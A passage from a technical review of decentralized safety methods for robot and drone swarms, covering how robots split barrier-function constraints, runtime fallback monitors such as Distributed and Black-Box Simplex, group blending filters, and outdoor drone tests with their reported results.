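5. Whenever a robot is using its fallback, at least one action satisfies all its half-constraints.

The 2020 paper described simultaneous updates as a simplification that could be relaxed, but the 2022 version calls them necessary and includes them in the theorem. If one robot calculates its half 50 milliseconds after the other, the limit $b_{ij}$ has changed. Each robot then satisfies half of a different total, and the two halves may not add up to either total.

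A robot that ignores the scheme does not immediately endanger a neighbour running its main controller, because the neighbour's monitor already allows for the worst case at the next step. But once the neighbour needs its fallback, it depends on the other robot to provide half of the separation. A TCAS aircraft is in much the same position when it meets one without TCAS.

Mehmood and colleagues approximate future margins from current rates of change, and they left a strict bound on the error for later work. The fallback holds each command for a tenth of a second, but the barrier theorem requires the condition to hold continuously. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes the half split as exact in continuous time. With small time steps the error should be small, but the published proof does not bound it.

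### How far each robot must sense

The second assumption requires a long enough sensing range. A robot just out of range is one that the monitor ignores, so it must be too far away to create an unrecoverable state before the next check. The condition for the range $r$ is

$$r > 2\bar v\eta + \frac{\bar v^2}{a} + d_{\min},$$

where $\bar v$ is the top speed and $\eta$ is the time between checks. The first term is the distance by which two robots can approach each other in one interval, meeting head-on at full speed. The second is the distance that they then need to brake, and the third is the distance that counts as a collision.

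In the flocking experiments, the top speed was 2.5, the maximum acceleration 5, the interval 0.1 seconds and the collision distance 2 (the paper gives no units of length, but metres are a natural reading). The terms are 0.5, 1.25 and 2, so the robots must sense further than 3.75 m. The experiments used a sensing range of 4 m, which is just enough. If the top speed were 10% higher, the robots would need more than 4.06 m, and if the interval were 0.15 seconds, they would need more than 4 m.

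### The robot in the middle

The fifth assumption is the hardest to satisfy, and it can fail with just three robots in a line. Suppose each neighbouring pair must gain 2 m/s² of separating acceleration, split equally, so that each robot must accelerate away from each neighbour by at least 1 m/s². The two outer robots can do this by accelerating outward. The middle robot cannot meet both of its requirements, because it would have to accelerate right by at least 1 m/s² to get away from the robot on its left, and left by at least 1 m/s² to get away from the robot on its right.

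No acceleration does both, however strong the motor, so the middle robot's problem is infeasible. Moving sideways would not help, because only acceleration along the line counts towards the halves.

A safe joint plan does exist:

| Robot | What its halves require | A joint plan that works |
|---|---|---|
| Left | At least 1 m/s² to the left | 2 m/s² to the left |
| Middle | At least 1 m/s² to the right and at least 1 m/s² to the left | 0 |
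| Right | At least 1 m/s² to the right | 2 m/s² to the right |

Each pair gains exactly the 2 m/s² it needs, so the robots are physically able to stay safe. The equal division makes the middle robot's problem impossible.

With only three robots, the result might well be harmless. The fallback maximizes the increase in the margins, so the outer robots would probably accelerate away harder than their halves require. But the theorem no longer guarantees this, and in a crowd the outer robots also have neighbours on their far sides.

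### What the simulations found

Mehmood and colleagues first simulated flocks of 15 robots. The main controller used three well-known flocking rules: keep away from close neighbours, move towards the centre of the group, and match the others' velocity. These rules do not guarantee that robots avoid each other. They ran 100 50-second simulations with this controller alone, starting from random positions, then repeated them from the same positions with Distributed Simplex.

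Without it, robots at times came closer than the collision distance during the first 42 seconds, but with it, no pair did in any of the 100 runs. The robots used the fallback for an average of 3.44% of the time, and it always had a solution. The 2020 paper reported only one run of this experiment with Distributed Simplex, in which the robots spent 2.47% of the time in fallback.

The researchers then doubled the flock to 30 robots with the other settings unchanged, and robots collided in 27 of 100 runs. They attribute these collisions to infeasibility. When a robot's fallback had no solution, the simulation gave it zero acceleration. Such states made up about one in 5,000 of those the researchers counted. A failure that is rare per decision can still be common per run, because 30 robots making 500 decisions each make 15,000 decisions in a run.

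They propose switching to the fallback earlier. At each step, the monitor calculates $\delta$, the largest margin by which a single action could satisfy all the robot's constraints. For the middle robot in the example, $\delta$ is −1, since even its best choice (zero acceleration) falls 1 m/s² short on both sides. A small positive $\delta$ is a warning that the robot's neighbours are boxing it in. The new monitor switches to the fallback whenever $\delta$ drops below a threshold, even if no collision is close.

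| When the fallback takes over | Runs with a collision | Time in fallback |
|---|---|---|
| A margin could become negative | 27 of 100 | 4.79% |
| The same, or $\delta$ is below 15 | 1 of 100 | 6.80% |
| The same, or $\delta$ is below 30 | 0 of 100 | 9.38% |

Eliminating the collisions roughly doubled the time robots spent in fallback. A further experiment measured how early each version switches by overriding the switch and letting the robot and its neighbours continue under their main controllers. With the original test, most robots then collided within three steps, so that test had switched with hardly any time to spare. The newer tests switched much earlier.

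No collisions in 100 runs is good evidence but not a proof, and it is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. The researchers attribute infeasibility either to switching too late or to a fallback too weak to prevent it, and the threshold addresses only late switching. For future work, they left a fallback that provably always has a solution, as well as tests on physical robots and groups of mixed types.

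They also tried the method on eight simulated robots crossing paths through a series of waypoints, and on a small electricity network whose voltages had to stay within limits, and infeasibility never arose in either. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, a 2026 survey of runtime assurance for communication networks, cites Distributed Simplex as a demonstration that runtime assurance extends to distributed control. It adds that this exposes a much harder problem, since engineers must reason about how independent controllers interact as well as about each decision.

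### Dividing the burden unequally

The three robots in a line all have a solution if the shares can be unequal, with the outer robots taking all the responsibility and the middle one taking none. Most later work still splits the constraint but changes the size of each share. The proof holds for any shares that add up to one, because the parts still sum to the original inequality.

In road traffic, an equal split is often wasteful. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* points out that half of the permitted decrease in the margin can go to a vehicle that is moving away and doesn't need it. Its method gives the responsibility to the approaching vehicle, such as the rear car of two in a lane. *GJK-CBF* (2026), a method for robots with complicated shapes, lets the user set each robot's share, for example according to its abilities, but assumes perfect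 communication.

*Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the shares from each robot's current ability to manoeuvre. Its simulations mixed five kinds of robot, from ones that can accelerate in any direction to ones that can only drive forwards and steer. With 30 robots and equal shares, a robot had no solution 3.48% of the time. The paper's method reduced this to 1.92%. The forward-only robots benefited most, going from 13.47% to 6.62%, while robots that could accelerate in any direction almost never lacked a solution under either method.

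The same experiments tested a method in which each robot, without relying on its neighbours to cooperate, treats them all as obstacles moving in the worst possible way. It produced few safety violations, but with 20 or 30 robots fewer than 5% reached their goals, and many froze. With the capability-based shares, 89.6% of the 30 robots arrived, but each trial had an average of five cases in which two robots came closer than the required distance, typically by a couple of centimetres. The safety theorem assumes that every robot's problem has a solution, and when one does not, the robot brakes as hard as it can.

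Other papers treat the shares as tasks to assign. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) uses an auction to decide which robot takes on each shared constraint. *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns whole constraints by solving an optimisation problem. It too assumes that each robot can satisfy whatever constraints it is assigned. It also assumes that the burden of taking on one constraint does not depend on which others the robot already has, and this assumption fails for the robot in the middle.

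In *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (CBF stands for control barrier function), Sah and Keshavan (2026) address infeasibility by looking for the shares of responsibility that leave the worst-placed robot with as much room as possible. They tested the method on groups of 6 to 12 simulated vehicles crossing a square about five metres wide. Each vehicle could accelerate only along its own heading, which makes conflicts much more likely.

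| How the group divides the constraints | Control steps with no solution | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 51.0% | 118 of 160 |
| Shares based on capability | 49.2% | 121 of 160 |
| Shares chosen to help the worst-placed robot | 6.2% | 24 of 160 |

These figures are for groups whose vehicles differed in strength. The capability-based shares, which follow the approach of Kim and colleagues, barely improved on equal ones here, although they nearly halved infeasibility in Kim and colleagues' own tests. The vehicles and the crowding were different, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a rule that considers robots two at a time is unreliable when each robot has many neighbours. The rate of infeasibility under equal shares ranges from a tiny fraction of a percent for the freely moving robots of Mehmood and colleagues to about half of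 all steps here, so a good result for one kind of robot is weak evidence about another.

The improvement depends on more than local information, because the calculation uses the positions and speeds of all the vehicles at once. The system then broadcasts each vehicle's shares, and each vehicle chooses its own action. A central controller that picked all the actions together did about equally well, with no solution in 5.6% of steps. In those steps, no joint action met every constraint, so no division into shares could have helped.

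There are also cases where a joint plan exists but no division of the constraints works, as Sah and Keshavan prove. In the example of three robots in a line, suppose instead that the right-hand robot can manage only 1 m/s². The middle robot must then accelerate left at 1 m/s² to make up the shortfall. This moves it towards the left-hand robot, which can compensate by accelerating left at 3 m/s². Both pairs then gain their 2 m/s². But a share can never be negative, so no division lets the middle robot move towards one neighbour while relying on that neighbour to move away faster.

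Having a solution now also doesn't guarantee one at the next step. Sah and Keshavan state that their test applies only to the present moment. Engineers call a method *recursively feasible* if a solution at one step ensures a solution at the next, and *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* aims for this property.

### Checking a plan for the whole group

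*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), from the same research group, removes both the division and the need to verify the fallback in advance. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, machines controlled by software.) The main controller and the fallback can both be neural networks, and both can be wrong.

At each step, the method works as follows:

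1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback adds further commands to it, making a complete plan that should end in a situation that is safe indefinitely. A car might pull over and stop, and a group of aircraft might fly in circles that do not cross.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout, the monitor stores it in place of the old one.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or if the check takes too long, the monitor keeps the old plan.
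5. The system carries out the next command in the stored plan.

The proof is that the system starts with a safe plan and the monitor only ever replaces it with another safe plan, so the system always has a safe plan to follow. When the fallback finds no solution, Distributed Simplex loses its guarantee, but Black-Box Simplex keeps following the old plan. Black-Box Simplex needs an accurate model of how the machines move, and if disturbances can affect them, the monitor has to check every path that could result.

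The researchers tried this with simulated F-16s and neural networks based on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The aircraft started around a circle and all flew towards its centre. The networks were designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft, and when there were three, two passed within 175 feet of each other. With Black-Box Simplex set to keep the three aircraft 1,500 feet apart, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft it was 1,500.5 feet, and they moved roughly like traffic on a roundabout, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

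This requires much more central knowledge than Distributed Simplex. The monitor has to know the state of every agent, have a model of how each one moves, receive a proposed plan for all of them, and be able to command them all. In the robot experiments, the main controller and the fallback were also central programs that planned for the whole group. Computation also grows with the number of agents. On a laptop, a simulation of one F-16 ran about 55 times faster than real time. If the laptop simulated 15 of them one after another, it could check only about seven seconds of each one's flight in the two seconds between decisions.

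With a joint plan, one conflict can also stop the whole group from making progress. In the original design, the monitor rejects a proposed plan if any two robots would collide, and the whole group returns to the stored plan. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues tested this design on robots crossing a circle to the opposite side. With 13 or more robots, none reached their destinations, because the group kept switching between crossing the circle and backing out of it.

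Their solution, *command blending*, returns robots to the stored plan one at a time. The monitor starts with the new plan, puts one of the conflicting robots back on its stored commands, and checks whether the mixture is safe. If it isn't, the monitor puts another robot back and checks again. In the worst case every robot ends up on the stored plan, which is already known to be safe, so the process always ends. With 13 robots, an average of 94% now reached their destinations. The figure fell to 80% with 15 robots and 59% with 16, so blending only raises the number of robots at which crowding becomes a problem. It can also require up to one safety check per robot at every step.

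Later researchers have moved the checking of plans back to the individual agents. In *R3R* (2025), each agent commits to a plan that ends in a fallback that stays safe indefinitely, and broadcasts the plan to the others. When an agent wants to change its plan, it checks the new one against its neighbours' committed plans and adopts it only if it is safe. The agents can replan at different times, so they do not need the simultaneous updates of Distributed Simplex, and no central monitor has to approve a plan for the whole group. But each agent has to receive its neighbours' plans and rely on the neighbours to follow them, because sensing their positions and speeds is no longer enough.

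## Why can actions that pass every local check fail together?

When robots all choose a new action at the same moment, ten or twenty times a second, they have no committed plans to check against, unlike the agents in R3R. Each robot must therefore make assumptions about what the others will do. If the assumptions don't match, every robot approves its own action, but no robot has tested the combination they carry out. This can cause a composition failure, in which actions that pass each agent's own check fail the safety check when executed together.

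Suppose two robots are driving in single file at 10 m/s, half a metre apart, and each can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s². Each robot's desired action is full acceleration, and its fallback is full braking. It can also blend the two on a scale from 0 (the fallback) to 1 (the desired action), so a blend of 0.9 means accelerating at 4 m/s² and 0.4 means braking at 1 m/s². Before using a blend for the next tenth of a second, each robot checks that both could still brake to a stop afterwards without touching.

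The rear robot tests 0.9, assuming the front robot will also use 0.9. The test passes because they would speed up together and keep their gap. The front robot has to give way to a third robot crossing ahead, so it tests 0.4, assuming the rear robot will also use 0.4. This test passes too, because they would slow down together.

| Rear robot's blend | Front robot's blend | Which robot tested this pair | Gap once both have stopped |
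|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Rear | 0.5 m |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Front | 0.5 m |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | Neither | None (they collide) |

After a tenth of a second, the rear robot is travelling at 10.4 m/s and the front one at 9.9 m/s. Even if both then brake fully, the rear robot travels about a metre further than the front one, and it had only half a metre to spare. The more cautious choice created this danger, even though neither robot is faulty.

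Two robots on their own would run the same test on the same data and normally settle on the same blend. Here they differ because the third robot is a neighbour of the front robot but not of the rear one. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) describes the general problem: a safety filter can easily manage the single constraint between two agents, but with more agents nearby, resolving one pair's conflict can create another with a third agent.

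### One blend for each group

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation*, prevent the mismatch by making all the robots in a group use the same blend. Their filter, CA-BRF, dates from October 2026 and comes from the team that developed the capability-based shares in the previous section. In the simulations, it repeats these steps 20 times a second:

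1. Each robot works out its desired action, which is the one closest to its navigation command that meets its equal share of every constraint. If no action does, it proposes to brake.
2. Each robot works out its fallback, a way of stopping that it can physically carry out.
3. Any two robots less than 3 m apart form a link. Robots connected by a chain of links form one group, even if those at the two ends are far apart.
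4. For each group, the filter tries a common blend of 1, then 0.9, 0.85 and so on down to 0. For each value, it calculates where every robot would be one step later. From there, it simulates the fallbacks of every linked pair until both robots are at rest.
5. The group uses the highest blend that passes for every robot and every linked pair. A robot with no links carries out its desired action.

In the single-file example, all three robots would belong to one group. The filter would reject 0.9 because of the crossing robot, and the rear robot would have to slow down along with the front one.

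Each fallback has to suit its robot. The simulations mixed five kinds of robot, and the simplest kind's fallback is to cancel its velocity. A car-like robot can turn only while it is rolling, so braking for a robot ahead makes it less able to steer away from another crossing its path. The filter also has to check that each robot can execute the blended command, because some robots can execute two commands separately but not a mixture of them.

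Each simulated stop must pass two tests. One requires the robots to stay far enough apart, and the other also accounts for how fast they are approaching each other. Kim and colleagues compared the tests on runs in which the filter was not in control. With 30 robots, the distance test alone detected 67% of violations in advance, at a median of 0.1 seconds (two control steps) before they occurred. The two tests together detected 97.8%, at a median of 0.85 seconds before.

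Like Black-Box Simplex, CA-BRF simulates every agent's fallback before it allows a new action. But CA-BRF needs to check only linked pairs, and it can move a group partway towards its fallbacks instead of switching to them completely.

### Why the robots always have a safe option

The proof starts from a group in which every linked pair is recoverable, meaning that if all the robots began their fallbacks now, each pair would stay far enough apart until both were at rest. If they do begin, then one step later the rest of each stop is what the filter had already simulated, plus one more moment at rest. The pair reaches no position that the simulation did not include, so its smallest margin cannot have shrunk, and it is still recoverable. A blend of 0 therefore always passes.

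The filter allows a higher blend only if that blend also leaves every linked pair recoverable. The group therefore stays recoverable from one step to the next, and there is always a blend the filter can allow.

Checking the pairs separately is enough here because each robot has only one fallback, which depends only on its own state. A robot in the middle of a line does not have to brake one way for its left neighbour and another way for its right. Its share of the barrier constraints may still be impossible to meet, but that affects only its desired action, not the guarantee.

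The theorem also assumes that every pair is recoverable when it first forms a link. The simulations easily met this assumption, because two robots meeting head-on at the top speed of 1 m/s, with brakes of 2 m/s², need only half a metre to stop, and they form a link at 3 m. The faster robots in the first section needed 20 m, so they would have to form links from much further away. A blind corner could break the assumption at any speed, because two robots may first detect each other when it is too late to stop. The simulated area had no obstacles, so it had no blind corners.

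The guarantee applies only at the instants when the robots choose new actions, not in between. It also requires every type of robot to have a fallback that stops it within a known time, which a fixed-wing drone doesn't have.

### What the experiments found

Kim and colleagues placed teams of 10, 20 and 30 robots at random in a square 11 m wide and gave each robot a random goal. They ran 50 trials of up to 50 seconds for each team size. To measure composition failures, they compared CA-BRF with a version in which each robot chose its own blend, assuming that its neighbours would use the same one.

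| | Each robot chooses its own blend | One blend per group |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with a composition failure, 20 robots | 13 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Trials with a composition failure, 30 robots | 26 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Time in full fallback, 30 robots | 0.7% | 8.6% |

The time in full fallback counts only robots that had a neighbour in range. A composition failure in this test means that the two robots can no longer count on their fallbacks to keep them apart, although they may still miss each other. The failures recurred when the researchers replayed the choices from the same positions, so they came from combining the choices and not from differences in the routes the robots had taken. Whenever a linked pair stopped being recoverable, a composition failure had come first.

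The paper also compares CA-BRF with four other methods. In these results, a violation means two robots came closer than the required distance, which is slightly larger than their bodies.

| Method | Robots that reached their goals safely, team of 10 | Team of 30 | Trials with a violation, team of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA-BRF | 98.0% | 85.6% | 0% |
| CA-BRF, but assuming that all robots brake alike | 96.8% | 74.9% | 28% |
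| Equal shares of each constraint, with no further check | 97.6% | 79.5% | 86% |
| Constraints based on a linear approximation of the fallbacks | 97.6% | 58.1% | 84% |
| Neighbours treated as worst-case obstacles | 54.8% | 5.1% | 100% |

With 10 robots, the first four methods perform almost identically, so a test on a small team would have given little reason to choose CA-BRF. With 30 robots, counting those that arrived after a violation, 90.2% reached their goals with equal shares alone and 85.6% with CA-BRF, so by this measure the guarantee reduced arrivals by about five percentage points.

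The simplified version of the filter assumes that all robots brake alike, so a robot doesn't need to know what kind of machine its neighbour is. To isolate the effect of this assumption, the researchers gave the simplified and full versions the same situations. With 30 robots, the simplified version accepted a blend that the full version rejected in 11.25% of the group decisions, and rejected one that the full version accepted in only 0.48%. Most of its errors were therefore on the dangerous side, presumably because it treated car-like robots as able to perform manoeuvres that they cannot.

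Treating neighbours as worst-case obstacles led to an average of 8.7 safety violations per trial, and only 6.7% of the 30 robots reached their goals. A similar method had caused few violations in the team's earlier experiments. A likely reason for the poor results is that a robot guarding against every move by many neighbours soon has no action that satisfies all its constraints, and no guarantee covers what it does next. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023) criticises worst-case control among people more mildly, calling it "often unnecessarily conservative" when both sides share responsibility for avoiding a collision.

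In a small physical test, five wheeled robots, each programmed to move like one of the five kinds, crossed a shared central area at up to 0.3 m/s. All five reached their goals without a collision under CA-BRF, but two collided under equal shares alone.

### When the group includes everyone

CA-BRF works on one group at a time, but groups merge as a space fills up. With 30 robots spread over 121 m², each robot has an average of about seven others within 3 m, so most of the team will often form a single group. One tight encounter then lowers the blend for robots on the far side of the square whose own way is clear. In the worst case, a conflict between two robots makes the whole group brake. This probably explains part of the rise in full-fallback use and some of the 14.4% of robots that did not arrive in time. Kim and colleagues do not guarantee that the robots will avoid deadlock.

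The robots can share the calculation. For each of the 20 possible blends, each robot records whether it could execute its own part, and each linked pair records whether it would remain recoverable. The group then picks the highest blend for which every answer is yes. The messages are tiny, but the answers must cross the whole group before any robot can act. In a chain of 30 robots, that takes 29 relays within a twentieth of a second. If one message is lost, robots in the same group could use different blends, which is the original problem.

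Optimising all the robots' actions jointly can take more time than is available. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a central program had 100 milliseconds to choose actions for all the vehicles on a simulated roundabout, but it took longer when there were 20 or more vehicles.

Agents can avoid some coordination work by agreeing on more before they meet. Without such an agreement, falling back separately may not be enough. In *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems* (2026), two agents independently switch to their fallbacks when their predicted time to collision becomes too short, but the paper acknowledges that such fallbacks often require agreement in advance.

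Its guarantee also weakens as the population grows, because the proof adds up the risks from every pair of agents. Suppose each pair has a 1% chance of losing its safety margin, and the fallbacks then prevent a collision 90% of the time. With two agents, the chance of no collision is guaranteed to be at least 99.9%. With thirty agents, which form 435 pairs, that guaranteed minimum falls to 56.5%. The true chance may be much higher, but the proof does not establish that.

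### Braking plans that neighbours can predict

A robot can predict a neighbour's fallback without receiving a message if the fallback leaves the neighbour no choices. *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (Schildbach, 2025) gives every robot the same contingency plan, which is to brake in a straight line at a constant rate and stop in as few time steps as possible. With a braking limit of 3 m/s² and time steps of 0.2 seconds, a robot moving at 2 m/s would stop in four steps, braking at 2.5 m/s². A robot's position and velocity determine its whole plan, so its neighbours can calculate the plan from their sensor measurements.

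Each robot then works out how far it may depart from its plan. For every future time step, it places a plane midway between its own position and its neighbour's in their braking plans, then shifts the plane towards itself by one robot radius. After its next action, the robot must still be able to brake to a stop without crossing any of these planes.

Suppose two robots have a radius of 1 m and would stop with their centres 6 m apart. The plane midway between them is 3 m from each centre, so after subtracting the radius, each may move its stopping point 2 m towards the other. If both use their full allowance, their centres end up 2 m apart and the robots just touch. Neither robot's test depends on the other's choice, so any action one accepts is compatible with any action the other accepts. This rules out composition failures as long as both robots draw the same plane.

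A robot also never runs out of options, because at the next step it can continue the braking plan it already has. The new planes lie midway between the robots' latest braking plans, which are at least two radii apart, so each plan stays on its own side. One drawback, as with equal shares of a constraint, is that a robot cannot use any room its neighbour leaves unused.

This works only if the robots are the same size, have the same acceleration limit, make decisions at the same moments, and measure each other's positions and velocities exactly. For example, if each robot measures its neighbour as 20 cm further away than it is, each places the middle plane 10 cm too far forward, and the two permitted regions overlap by 20 cm. Schildbach leaves measurement errors, unsynchronised clocks and mixed types of robot for future work.

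Schildbach tested the method in two simulations with five robots each. In one, the robots moved between random targets for 80 seconds, and in the other they passed through a bottleneck. They never collided or ran out of permitted actions, but they sometimes deadlocked. Symmetrical starting positions make deadlocks more likely, so Schildbach randomised the starting positions in the bottleneck simulation. In the first simulation, one robot could not quite reach its target because another had already parked at a target less than two radii away. The robots exchanged no messages, so they could not coordinate to make room.

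*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* extends this idea to vehicles with different sizes and brakes, but requires one broadcast per step. Each vehicle broadcasts its state and route, which its neighbours use to calculate how it would brake along that route. Each pair measures both vehicles' departures from their braking plans along the same line. Because this line is based on the broadcast data rather than on either vehicle's new action, the two departures cannot add up to more than the available room.

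The same experiments also tested a version without the common line. Each vehicle compared its new plan with the other's braking plan and allowed itself half of the permitted loss of margin. But both vehicles could depart from their braking plans at once, and the direction in which two rectangular vehicles are closest changes as they turn, so two plans that each passed this check were not always safe together. The vehicles lost their guarantee in 4 of 60 runs, although none collided. With the common line, they kept it in all 60.

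The method with the common line also performed about as well as the central program. Similar numbers of vehicles reached their exits, and they used full fallbacks less often (3.3 times per 1,000 vehicle decisions, compared with 7.4). On the roundabout, each vehicle's calculation averaged 8 milliseconds even with 50 vehicles. These results suggest that vehicles can avoid composition failures without all using a common blend, if each pair measures its departures in the same way.

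The method assumes that broadcasts are reliable and immediate and that all vehicles cooperate. In a simulation based on recorded traffic, the vehicles had an even chance of entering the roundabout ahead of a circulating vehicle that was 1.4 seconds away. Human drivers had an even chance at 3.9 seconds. Entering a 1.4-second gap can be safe if the circulating vehicle brakes when necessary, and in one example it had to slow from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s. A human driver who expected to have right of way might not brake in time, and the method has not yet been tested in traffic that includes human drivers or pedestrians.

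### A leader's path as everyone's fallback

Aircraft flying in formation share a route, which can also serve as their fallback. In *Multi-Agent gatekeeper*, Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) first calculate a path for the leader that avoids every known obstacle and that the aircraft can physically fly. The other aircraft hold their positions beside the leader while this is safe. If it stops being safe, they join the leader's path and fly in single file.

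Each follower always has a committed plan to fly in formation for a while, turn onto the leader's path, and then stay on it. To update the plan, the follower looks for the latest moment it could leave the formation and still join the path safely. It checks the resulting plan against the obstacles and every other aircraft's committed plan. If no new plan passes, the follower continues with its old one, as in Black-Box Simplex and R3R.

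The common path makes it easier to check whether aircraft will stay separated far into the future. Two aircraft following it at the same constant speed stay the same distance apart along the path, so a follower needs only a large enough gap when it joins. But where the path bends, aircraft that are far apart along it may be close together in the air. On a hairpin turn, for example, one might be coming back as another is going out. The method therefore adds a margin based on the path's shape to the required gap.

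The followers also have to take turns planning. If two of them planned at once, both could choose the same gap on the path, because each would have checked only the other's old plan. Vielmetti and colleagues prevent this by giving each aircraft its own time slot for planning. Each aircraft computes its own plan, but it needs the committed plans of all the others. The wait for a turn also gets longer as the fleet grows. If each slot lasted 50 milliseconds, each of 30 followers could update its plan only every 1.5 seconds.

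Before they start, the aircraft must agree on the path, the spacing and the order of turns. They then make their first plans one after another, and the method cannot start unless every aircraft finds a valid plan. During the flight, if a message is late or lost, an aircraft may check its plan against another aircraft's outdated plan. The proof rules this out by assuming instant communication between all the aircraft. It also assumes a complete map of fixed obstacles. A crane missing from the map could block every aircraft's fallback at once.

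Vielmetti and colleagues tested Multi-Agent gatekeeper in 100 simulated trials in which a leader and two followers flew among 25 randomly placed columns. No aircraft collided in any trial. They also tested two standard methods. One, which repeatedly planned a short distance ahead, avoided all collisions in 68 trials, and a control barrier method did so in 22. When either of these methods had no solution, the researchers allowed aircraft to fly too close to each other but penalized it. The planning method kept a tighter formation, with an average error of 4.3 m compared with 6.3 m for Multi-Agent gatekeeper. With only two followers and so many columns, the trials may have tested obstacle avoidance more than coordination.

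Three small quadcopters also flew through a narrow gate five times without a collision, breaking their formation to pass in single file. The researchers had calculated the flight plans beforehand, because planning and sharing plans on board was too difficult. The flights therefore show that real aircraft can follow such plans, but they did not test whether the aircraft can make and exchange plans in time.

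### Auctioning the duty to give way

Two agents can also agree that only one of them will act to keep them apart. A fixed priority, such as one based on aircraft addresses, would determine which agent acts, but it might choose the one that would find it harder to move. In *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters*, the two agents exchange bids, and the one that would have to change its plans less becomes responsible for keeping them apart.

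Suppose two agents need 2 m/s² of separating acceleration. Agent A plans to accelerate away from B at 1.5 m/s², so it would have to change its plan by 0.5 m/s². Agent B plans to accelerate towards A at 1 m/s², so it would have to change by 3 m/s². Each agent's bid is the square of its change, 0.25 for A and 9 for B, and A takes on the duty because its bid is lower. If an agent's limits prevent it from making the change, its bid is infinite. If both bids are infinite, both agents take on the duty until one can manage alone.

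The agents have to agree beforehand on how to calculate a bid and how many duties each can hold. They also need a shared assumption about the loser's behaviour. In the paper, the winner assumes that the losing neighbour will accelerate away from it equally hard if the agents can communicate, and that the neighbour will not accelerate at all if they cannot.

Either assumption can lead to a composition failure. In the example, suppose A makes the more cautious assumption, that B will not accelerate. A accelerates away at 2 m/s², which passes its own check. B has no duty towards A, so it follows its original plan of accelerating towards A at 1 m/s². The pair gets only 1 m/s² of the 2 m/s² it needs. Under the more optimistic assumption, A would expect B to provide half the separation and stick to its own original 1.5 m/s², leaving the pair with only 0.5 m/s².

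*Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that prevents such failures. Its safety theorem requires that the responsible agent never underestimate how hard its neighbour will accelerate towards it. The agent could meet this condition by assuming the hardest possible acceleration from every neighbour it is responsible for, but that brings back some of the excessive caution of worst-case control. Alternatively, the neighbours could promise not to accelerate towards the responsible agent, but that would give a duty back to agents that had been relieved of one.

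The auction can also fail when messages are lost, because each agent may believe that the other has won, and then neither acts. The auction paper reports that agents stayed safely apart in simulated examples with 3, 8 and 20 agents in a square 6 m wide, but it gives no failure rates.

Autenrieb and colleagues replace the auction with a central program that assigns all the duties at once. In their simulation of 100 agents, the last agent reached its goal after 7.5 seconds with assigned duties, compared with 22.6 seconds when every agent guarded against all its neighbours. Without assigned duties, several agents kept reacting to the same encounter and their paths oscillated. But the simulation ignored limits on acceleration, so every agent could accelerate enough to carry out any duty it received.

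## How well does collision avoidance work in drone swarms?

Researchers have tested most of the methods described so far in simulation or on a few robots indoors, where motion-capture cameras measure positions precisely and messages usually arrive. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 recent conference papers on groups of robots and found that only 8% reported outdoor experiments, and 1% reported outdoor experiments with more than three drones. The paper then tested collision avoidance outdoors on eight quadcopters with small, low-power radios, which were subject to satellite-positioning errors and gusts of wind.

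### An outdoor test with eight drones

Each drone checks for collisions twice a second:

1. It estimates its position and velocity, allowing for errors of 1.5 m and 1.5 m/s.
2. It calculates a box that should contain every position it could reach in the next four seconds. Engineers call the full set of states a machine could reach its *reachable set*, and the box is a simple approximation of it.
3. It broadcasts the box to the other drones, along with the time of the calculation.
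4. When another drone's box arrives, it checks that the box has not expired, then checks whether the two boxes overlap.
5. If they overlap, it brakes and hovers until the ground station sends an all-clear.

Broadcasting the box saves computation. If the drones broadcast only their positions and velocities, each would have to calculate the boxes of all seven others as well as its own.

A box that is too large causes false alarms. The drone first calculates the box in a single four-second step, which is fast but makes the box larger than necessary. It then keeps halving the step and recalculating until it reaches its time limit of 5 milliseconds. In one example, two drones' boxes overlapped after 1 millisecond of calculation but not after 50, so the extra time removed a false alarm.

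Even an accurate box is cautious, because it covers all four seconds at once. Two drones that would cross the same spot three seconds apart still trigger the fallback. But the box allows less for sudden turns than the worst-case checks in earlier sections. The calculation projects the drone's current velocity forward with a margin for error, so a drone that turns hard can leave the box it has just broadcast. The other drones then have outdated information until its next message arrives.

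Radio delays were far longer than computing delays. These are the longest times that any drone recorded in the second of two rounds of flights:

| Step | Longest time |
|---|---|
| Calculating the box | 5.3 milliseconds |
| Sending it to another drone | 2.8 seconds |
| Decoding a received box | 0.07 milliseconds |
| Checking for an overlap | 0.7 milliseconds |

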